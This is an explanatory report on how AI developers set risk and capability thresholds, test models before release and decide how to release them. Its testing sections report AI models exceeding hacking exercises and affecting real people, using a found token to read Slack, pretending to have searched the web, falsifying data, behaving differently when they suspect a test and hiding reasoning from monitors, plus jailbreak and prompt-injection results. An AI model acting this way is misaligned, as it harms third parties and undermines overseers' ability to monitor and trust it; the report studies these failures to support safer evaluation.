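The exercise still helps identify which guesses matter. Here, the answer depends heavily on the number of attackers and how much the model helps them, but hardly at all on the chance of success without AI, so research money should go to estimating the first two.

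### Whether to decide by risk or by capability

Koessler and colleagues conclude that a calculation like this should not yet determine whether a company releases a model. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The risk estimate should be only one of several considerations in setting a capability threshold. A company might keep its threshold unchanged despite a worrying estimate because it has good reason to distrust the estimate or the capability is also very useful.

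The case for keeping risk thresholds is that they concern what people care about. They also use the same units for different dangers, so a company can see whether it is putting too much effort into preventing cyberattacks and too little into preventing biological threats. Writing down a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy to do when the inputs are this uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different group of assessors, so that no group estimates the final number.

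By contrast, testers can already check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and so can outsiders with access to it. But capability is only a proxy for risk, so a company can choose the wrong capability to measure, or unknowingly set its biology threshold at a point ten times as dangerous as its cyber threshold. A capability threshold may also be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model and defences may improve. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to disaster and seldom how likely that was.

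The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also favours capability thresholds for now. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its brief also considers compute and outcome thresholds. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, which is easy to measure but such a poor indicator of danger that the Forum would use it only to pick out models for closer study. An outcome threshold is based on whether the model could uniquely enable any of a list of intolerable events. The brief calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, and most developers use them, including OpenAI with its High and Critical levels. The brief doesn't mention that they also suit the Forum's members because a company with only capability thresholds never has to publish the number of deaths it would risk.

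Campos and colleagues want that number published. In their scheme, any two of the tolerable risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. In the invented example, a tolerance of 0.0001 and a model that can coach a beginner through one stage require safeguards that let through no more than 2.2%. If the best available safeguards let through 10%, the developer must instead limit the model's capability, so that without safeguards it would raise each person's chance from 1 in 100,000 to no more than 3 in 100,000. Campos and colleagues think the second situation is the normal one, because developers have few safeguards that work against the worst risks. They say that if the safeguards can't reach the required level, development must stop until the safeguards can.

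They illustrate this with a fictional rule that once a model solves 60% of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark, the developer must protect it against theft to a specified standard. In the example, this protection keeps the chance of $500 million of damage below 1% a year. They concede in a footnote that current methods can't establish such a link with any confidence. As an intermediate step, they would accept a numerical probability attached to a scenario described in words, such as a yearly limit on the chance that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Few companies had done even this by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave most of the frameworks it assessed a score of 0% for stating a tolerance in numbers.

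*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts on these questions, collected in September and October 2024. The survey team came from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The table paraphrases some of the survey's statements and gives the average response to each, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

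| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| No reliable methods exist for estimating the risks | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Limits of existing model tests make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 1.21 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
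| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Nobody may deploy a model that exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |

The experts wanted both capability thresholds and risk thresholds, but they didn't trust the measurements behind either. Their support for basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds was lukewarm and varied by employer, with private-sector respondents averaging −0.08 and everyone else 0.70. The reason for this gap is unclear from the survey. Private-sector respondents may know better how poor the estimates are, or they may dislike a rule that could stop a release.

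The survey has its own slant, because most of the invitations went to a network of policy experts attached to the OECD and respondents were not asked whether thresholds were a good idea. Some of the statements also tested the 2024 proposal, which Schuett had co-written.

### Tolerances from other industries

A developer that wants a number for tolerable harm can look at what regulators accept elsewhere. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, does this with figures from a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more. The highest tolerable frequency ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year, depending on the country and industry. The level that regulators called broadly acceptable was generally a hundred times lower.

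Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested that AI companies set the threshold for their highest safety level in that range, and the threshold for the level below it a hundred times lower. Both would apply to the risk before safeguards. They compared this with the first version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, which tentatively proposed that a model would reach the top level when the risk of misuse with AI equalled the risk without it. Some research puts the chance of a biological catastrophe without AI at about 1 in 100 a year, which would have made Anthropic's threshold a hundred times looser than the loosest limit in the survey.

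The invented tolerance of 0.0001 is also at the loose end of the range. At the strict end, the safeguards could let through only one part in 45 million of the added risk, and no developer could demonstrate that. Koessler and colleagues report a similar spread. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations treat 1 in a billion as unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion as acceptable. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few systematically compared costs and benefits, so an AI company that adopts one of these limits may be using a number that was already borrowed from elsewhere.

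A limit on harm also needs a unit, and AI has no obvious one. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear rules count risk per plant per year. For AI, a limit on harm within twelve months of release would leave out a weapon that takes three years to build. It also matters how many routes to harm one limit covers. US regulators once allowed 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced these with a combined limit of about 100 in a million. If the invented model opened up four routes to mass death, a tolerance of 0.0001 for each would permit 0.0004 in total.

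Critics of the comparison also argue that AI is too different for these numbers to carry over. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that nuclear engineers often estimate risk from records of component failures. AI developers have no such records for catastrophes, so they ask experts. Aviation safety also deals mostly with accidents, while AI developers have to plan for people who cause harm on purpose and who look for another jailbreak after one is fixed.

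The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that some participants in a discussion at the 2025 summit replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people first talked about thresholds for it. That is a fair answer to the lack of history, but it doesn't address the problem of adversaries. On average, experts in the Oxford survey agreed both that limits from other industries might not suit AI (0.82) and that risk thresholds should draw on them (0.61).

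Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is the best place to start using numerical estimates. Organisations already report attacks, so analysts have a record to compare their estimates against. AI will also probably cause minor harm to weak systems before major harm to strong ones, and analysts could use the minor incidents to correct their estimates.

### Measuring against what is already available

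The hypothetical model added 0.0045 expected successes a year compared with a world without AI. Developers usually measure risk this way and call it "marginal risk", because a model that repeats what anyone can find in a library does little harm. The increase should be an absolute number rather than a percentage because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

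Choosing the world to compare with is difficult. Suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, and all fifty people know about it. Each of them now has a 1 in 10,000 chance whatever the developer does. Compared with that world, the developer's own model adds no risk, so by this calculation the developer could remove every safeguard. The rival could then use the same calculation to justify having no safeguards, because the developer's model has none either.

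*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models as a baseline, some only by implication. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause, in which it promised to press the US government for regulation.

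Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning can be sound, but only if would-be attackers know about the unguarded model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Each of these conditions often fails. Developers also struggle to measure their own models, let alone a competitor's, and some of the competitor's safeguards may be invisible from outside. For harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, the argument fails because a second unguarded model reaches more people. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax a safety rule because a competitor had killed more passengers.

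Risk can also build up without anyone behaving badly. If ten developers each add 0.0001, every one of them is within its limit, but the total is ten times what the first developer thought tolerable. The Frontier Model Forum's report calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, would prevent it. The Forum objects that a developer holding to a fixed standard could fall behind less careful competitors, and that the dangers in the world change for reasons unrelated to AI. Both points are true, but the competitive disadvantage doesn't make the added risk any smaller. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. Publishing the added risk against both the pre-AI and post-AI baselines would take little work and would show how much of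 a low figure is due to counting other companies' models in the baseline.

### Why everyday harms rarely have a number

The Frontier Model Forum would exclude everyday harms from safety frameworks and reserve the frameworks for dangers that go beyond what existing tools allow, could hurt people on a large scale, could happen by a credible route, and might be sudden or irreversible.

The harms a developer can count are the ones without a numerical limit, and one likely reason is that the number would be embarrassing. If 10,000 people a month ask the invented bank-fraud model for a scam text and it refuses 98% of them, it still produces 200 scam texts a month. Few managers would sign a document that calls 200 acceptable, but whoever chose the 98% refusal rate accepted something like it. A published figure could also be awkward in court. Williams and colleagues, discussing companies that weaken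 their safeguards, note that a company that recognised a risk earlier will find it hard to call the harm unforeseeable.

A better reason is that the developer can count the texts but rarely learns which were sent or who replied, so it can't count the victims. Another is that some harms have no natural unit. Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can sensibly put numbers on damage to people's rights or to the quality of public information. For those harms, they would describe a set of scenarios and rank how fully each has come about. Zero is also the wrong target for many everyday harms, because a model that refuses every conversation about self-harm also turns away people who are asking for help.

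Developers therefore manage these harms as in the bank case, with minimum test scores, severity grades, and monitoring counts that show whether things are getting better or worse. The closest idea in other industries is the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which many regulators apply to risks between the negligible and unacceptable levels. Under this rule, the company keeps reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Critics call the rule vague, and it does leave "grossly" open to interpretation.

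Deriving the threshold this way at least exposes a tradeoff that a 98% refusal rate alone does not show. Suppose the developer can raise the rate to 99%, but only by also refusing 3,000 more harmless requests a month from bank trainers, journalists and people who think they are being cheated. The model would produce 100 fewer scam texts a month, with thirty wrong refusals for each one prevented, and the policy's owner would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

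## Testing a model before release

Once a developer has set its thresholds, it has to determine whether a new model falls above or below them. This takes several tests because the results inform different decisions. The developer tests the model without safeguards to decide whether to train it further, and with every safeguard switched on to decide whether to release it to the public.

### The bare model and the safeguarded system

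The bare model is the trained model alone, including any refusals it learned in training. The safeguarded system adds the classifiers, tool restrictions and account checks that surround the model in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, and that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. A test of Mythos would therefore overstate what an ordinary Fable user can get, and a test of Fable would understate what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

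| Test | What to run it on | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed requests | Bare model | Whether to train the model further |
| Needless refusals | Bare model, then again with classifiers on | Whether to loosen a rule or a cut-off |
| Jailbreaks | Bare model, then the safeguarded system | How much the other safeguards must catch |
| Dangerous capabilities | Bare model, with refusals removed or discounted | Which safeguards the model needs |
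| Behaviour when using tools | Both | Which actions need a person's approval |
| Human red-teaming | Safeguarded system | Whether the safeguards are ready |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes most of these tests. For disallowed requests, OpenAI collected difficult conversations from real use, focusing on cases its existing models handled badly, and checked whether Astra's answers broke OpenAI's rules. It switched off the outer safeguards so they couldn't hide a weakness in the model. It also compared these results with how well Astra handled legitimate requests, because a model can easily improve on one kind of request by getting worse at the other. Astra did better than its predecessors on both.

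However, testing the model alone can understate how often harmless requests are refused. Suppose the model in the bank case refuses 2% of harmless requests and the fraud classifier blocks 5% of the rest. About 7% of harmless requests then fail, and a team that tested only the model won't know why users are complaining.

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of attacks and with attackers that read each answer and adjust. Other models wrote the fixed set, with instructions to break earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to look worse than Astra. The adaptive test is harder because the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Both tests measured the model alone, without the classifiers that OpenAI says make a successful jailbreak much harder in practice.

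Prompt injection scores depend heavily on how successes are counted. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or email so that a model working for someone else obeys them. In OpenAI's test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 different attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would mean about 0.6% per attempt, which is much closer to the 0.21% success rate in OpenAI's test.

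### Capabilities, tools and human attackers

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if all its refusals failed, but a refusal during testing can easily be mistaken for inability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 unpublished questions about practical laboratory problems, with a warning level of 80%, the experts' consensus score. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The real figure is somewhere in between, and OpenAI used the higher one as a precaution. It also treats all its capability scores as lower bounds, since better prompting or extra training might raise them.

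A capability test can inform a decision only if someone has said beforehand which score would matter. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that these results did not cross the company's next biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would cross it.

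When a model can use tools, testers have to check its actions as well as its words. OpenAI put Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. The task instructions were ambiguous, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, meaning standing instructions on when to ask the user before acting.

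| Share of runs | Sol alone | Sol with policy | Astra alone | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol but only a small one to Astra. Anyone who compared Sol with the policy to Astra without it would see a fall from 8.0% to 3.4% and miss most of the improvement in the model itself. The last row shows that the policy did nothing to stop Astra leaking data, so a deployer worried about leaks would need another safeguard.

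Testing a model without its safeguards is itself risky when the model can use tools. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access but without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a plausible range of 11% to 35%), and its actions affected real people and organisations. This rate doesn't estimate how often a Fable customer would see such behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a smart misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators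 therefore want outside testing to start during training.

Human red-teamers attack the whole system, and skilled ones nearly always get through, so a developer learns little from a pass or fail result and more from how much effort the attack took. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any forbidden request. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, although the testers could still find some way around every system's safeguards. This measure helps a developer decide whether its safeguards would deter casual attackers. It is less reassuring about determined ones, because once someone finds a jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds.

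### What a pass rate supports

Suppose a model passes 300 tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would produce no failures.

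| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A model that gets through 300 trials without a failure could still write 100 scam texts a month if it receives 10,000 fraud requests in that time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials, which is feasible with automatic grading but not if people have to read the answers.

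When a model fails some test prompts, the range of plausible refusal rates widens. The model in the bank case failed 9 of its original 500 prompts, so its true refusal rate on such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 96.6% to 99.2%. To be 95% confident that the model met the 98% minimum, the developer should have accepted no more than four failures in 500.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred prompts made by putting 30 bank names into ten templates are closer to ten trials than to 300, since a model that fails on one template will probably fail on it with every name. Sending a single prompt 300 times gives a bound for that prompt only. Even then, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out, a tester who reaches a closed model over the internet can't verify that the runs are independent.

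### Why test prompts differ from real requests

The bound applies only to the kind of prompt in the test, and test prompts are not a random sample of real use. Testers choose hard cases on purpose, so the measured failure rate is higher than it would be in ordinary use, as OpenAI warns readers of its results. Testers also leave out the kinds of prompts they didn't think of, which makes the rate look better than it should.

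Small changes in the wording of a test's instructions can greatly change its results. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A tester who used only one version might have reported either rate, depending on the wording they chose.

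Adversaries, unlike ordinary users, search for failures. If a model writes the scam text for only 1 wording in 100,000, ordinary users might almost never see it. A fraudster whose program tries 1,000 wordings an hour would need about 100 hours on average to find one that works, and could then reuse it and post it online. For the people who copy it, the failure rate is close to 100%. A pass rate on randomly chosen prompts is therefore good evidence about accidents but weak evidence about attacks, so developers also need adaptive tests and red-teaming.

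### Replaying real use with a new model

The obvious way to test a model's ordinary behaviour is to use what people really ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a user's message. The candidate model writes the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations.

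OpenAI uses the method alongside targeted tests and red-teaming. It can't replace them, because a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its accuracy also depends on people using the new model much as they used the old one, which is doubtful when the new model can do things that nobody thought to ask for.

The run for Astra used 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had both Sol and Astra produce a new final turn. Neither could access live systems, so another language model imitated their tools' responses, running code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace when possible. A monitor graded each result for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would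 strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off a monitoring system.

Flags at level 3 or above fell by 53%, from 73 for Sol (0.135% of tasks) to 34 for Astra (0.063%). With counts this small, the true fall could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. Neither model received a level 4 flag. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, although Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one level 3 case, an employee asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token in the settings and, without asking, used it to read Slack messages.

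The simulation was realistic, but a model could sometimes spot it. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real final turn from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated turn 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI treats the results more as a signal about internal use than as a measure of safety for the public, whose tasks are different.

### How good the forecasts have been

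Williams and colleagues checked the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. The results are mixed:

- Among disallowed-content categories where the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, built from difficult prompts, got 7 right.
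- Forecast and real rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91) across 60 comparisons. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecaster who knew only that would also get a high correlation.
- For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially.
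- The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce. The method seems most useful for noticing that a problem is about to get better or worse. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, although they established this only afterwards. It isn't yet reliable enough for a developer that needs to know whether a rate will be 2 or 40 per 100,000. The checks against later use come from chat. For coding agents, the best evidence is that replaying tasks with the same model gave rates similar to the real ones.

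Outsiders can't see a company's private conversations, so the researchers also tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI saw little reason to expect this to work, because people had volunteered those chats and people's use of chatbots has changed since. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so outsiders can use the public chats for a rough independent check.

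### Contaminated and saturated tests

If a test, or something close to it, was in a model's training data, the model's score partly reflects memory. This is called contamination. In the bank case, the retrained model gave the right answer to 54 of the 60 prompts with a training pretext. If the developer had used those 60 prompts in the retraining, the result would be little evidence of how the model will handle the next fraudster's pretext. The developer can address this by writing new prompts under the same rule. If the model gets 54 of the old prompts right and 41 of the new ones, the developer should use the second score.

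OpenAI took several precautions of this kind with Astra. The 60 laboratory questions have never been published, an attacker that was not used in training wrote half of the fixed jailbreaks, and OpenAI built some of its alignment tests only after training had finished.

A test is saturated when recent models all score so well that it no longer separates them. OpenAI has dropped two of its old prompt-injection tests for this reason and may retire two of its four tests for the lower biology threshold. If a model gets everything right on a capability test, it is at least as capable as the test can measure, so the developer should assume it has crossed the threshold and use a harder test to find out by how much. Refusing every prompt on a refusal test may mean that the model is safe or that the prompts are out of date. Errors in the answer key can also stop scores from rising before they reach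 100%, and OpenAI thinks scores on its main health test are close to that limit.

### Graders and test set-ups that go wrong

Other language models grade most of these tests, and they sometimes miss real failures or flag acceptable responses. Missed failures mean that the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate has to be higher. If the grader catches only 80% of real failures, 300 tests with no failures flagged give an upper bound of 3 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, instead of 1%.

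False alarms matter most when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless task in 2,000 would produce about 27 false flags in OpenAI's 54,218 tasks, not far short of the 34 flags that Astra received. People therefore need to read the flagged cases before anyone quotes the rate. The comparison between Astra and Sol also relies on a monitor that judged the models by their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags from Sol to Astra may therefore come from misbehaviour that was harder to see.

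UK AISI had the same difficulty when it counted how often models cheat in its tests. It refined its monitor several times and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand, but still describes its counts as lower bounds. In one case, UK AISI had misconfigured a hacking task so that nobody could solve it, and the model went as far as running code on an outside service to get at UK AISI's own systems. A test team that saw only the score would have recorded a failure to solve the task. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test.

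### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Testers often check the model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test, but this may become harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in the Institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

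Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, often from signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests, and about the same share of simulated ones. This is a strong argument for testing models by replaying real use. The advantage is smaller when a model uses tools. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.8% in the original records.

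A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, so Anthropic examines the model's internal activity to find out whether it did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction this awareness changed the choices, or by how much. The audit is too optimistic if the model behaved better because it suspected a test, and may be too pessimistic if the model did something reckless because it thought nothing was real.

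Developers have good reason to resist the pessimistic reading, which is tempting because it lets them dismiss a bad result as a false alarm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulation to recreate the July incident, which involved real people. They found that Mythos 5 often decided the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation.

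Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects it is being tested, and running more trials doesn't fix this. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data, and it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. It never did so in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause. For those 20,000 runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo concluded that its low rates weren't substantial evidence either way, given this level of awareness and only three days of testing.

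One partial check is to look only at cases where the model voiced no suspicion of being tested. When OpenAI did this with the Codex tasks, Astra still had 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This check can't rule out unvoiced suspicion. A better one is to run the same task twice, once with an obvious sign of a test and once without, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a model's ability to tell a test from real use as something to measure separately from its willingness to sabotage research.

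### Turning results into actions

Suppose the bank developer has a new model that can also use tools. The table gives five invented results and a reasonable response to each.

| Result | What it supports | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 1,000 new bank-fraud prompts, and 2% of harmless lookalikes refused | The failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.8%, well within the 2% allowed, and few honest users suffer | **Release**, as far as ordinary fraud requests are concerned |
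| Usable scam texts for 12 of 60 prompts with a new pretext, "I work in the bank's fraud department" | A specific weakness that any fraudster could find and repeat | **Fix** by retraining, then test with prompts the model has not seen |
| 62% on a biology test with a warning level of 80%, or 85% with refusals counted as correct | The model may be above the level, and its refusals hide how far | **Restrict** biology help to vetted users until a better test settles it |
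| 15 confirmed cases of using a password without permission in 50,000 replayed tasks | About 300 cases a month if users set a million similar tasks | **Add monitoring** that stops the task and asks the user |
| No deception in 400 trials, but the model voiced suspicion of a test in 280 | The 120 other trials support a bound of only 2.5%, and silent suspicion could make even that too low | **Test again** on replayed tasks with fewer signs of a test |

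Retraining affects the other actions because it produces a different model, to which the other four results no longer strictly apply. Training a model to distrust people who claim to work in a fraud department could easily make it refuse real bank staff, and the share of harmless requests it refuses might rise from 2% to 10%. The developer should therefore retrain first and rerun all five tests on the new version. OpenAI similarly retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses haven't returned.

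## Deciding whether and how to release

After retraining its model and rerunning the tests, the developer has to decide who may use the model and on what terms. Passing the fraud test doesn't settle this, because the same model may be able to help someone make a weapon. A worrying biology result doesn't settle it either, because the developer can withhold biology help and release the rest. The decision has five steps:

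1. Decide which capability thresholds the model has crossed.
2. Identify the safeguards that those capabilities require.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work.
4. Judge the residual risk.
5. Choose a form of release: to everyone, in stages, to vetted users only, or to nobody.

If the residual risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards or narrows the release, then judges the risk again.

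### The same model released in different ways

Suppose the retrained model gets the same ambiguous biology result as before, so the developer assumes that it has crossed the threshold.

The developer can then reuse the hypothetical calculation behind the threshold. In it, a model that freely helped all fifty would-be attackers would add 45 successful attacks per 10,000 years, and the developer tolerates at most one. Each attacker with free access adds 0.9, so even one brings the total close to the limit.

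| Form of release | How much help attackers get | Extra attacks per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with ordinary safeguards | 5% of the added risk gets through | 2.25 |
| Everyone, with advanced biology help blocked | 1% gets through | 0.45 |
| The same, plus full access for vetted laboratories | As above, but one attacker a year passes the vetting | 1.34 |
| The same, with stricter vetting | As above, but one attacker passes every three years | 0.75 |
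| Anyone can download the model | All of it gets through, because users can remove the safeguards | 45 |

Restricting the model to vetted users is safe only if the vetting is good. Admitting one attacker a year among thousands of honest biologists takes the developer over its limit, even though that is a very low error rate. The table also leaves out the benefits of release. Withholding the model adds no attacks but helps nobody, so the developer needs some other way to decide how much the biologists' work is worth.

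A staged release can improve the estimates. The developer might begin with thirty laboratories it already knows, count how often its safeguards block their work, and pay red-teamers to try to get through the vetting. This is much better at revealing frequent problems than rare ones, because a month without an attack provides almost no evidence about a danger measured in attacks per 10,000 years.

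### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's procedure follows the five steps fairly closely.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, such a model gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens.

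OpenAI first runs automated tests, with warning levels fixed in advance. If the results are unclear, it can commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials or red-teaming by experts. The company's safety advisers consider the score together with how trustworthy the test was.

If a model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards for each. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and what result would be good enough. A Safeguards Report contains this information and an assessment of the residual risk. The advisers can then recommend release or ask for more evidence, stronger safeguards, or a narrower release. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

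OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests on the safeguarded model but now calls that approach flawed. A safeguarded model that refuses 60 questions about laboratory work will score zero, but that score doesn't show how the model responds when an attacker rewords the questions.

The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not what probability of it is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises its clearer structure and its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't state a required level of assurance.

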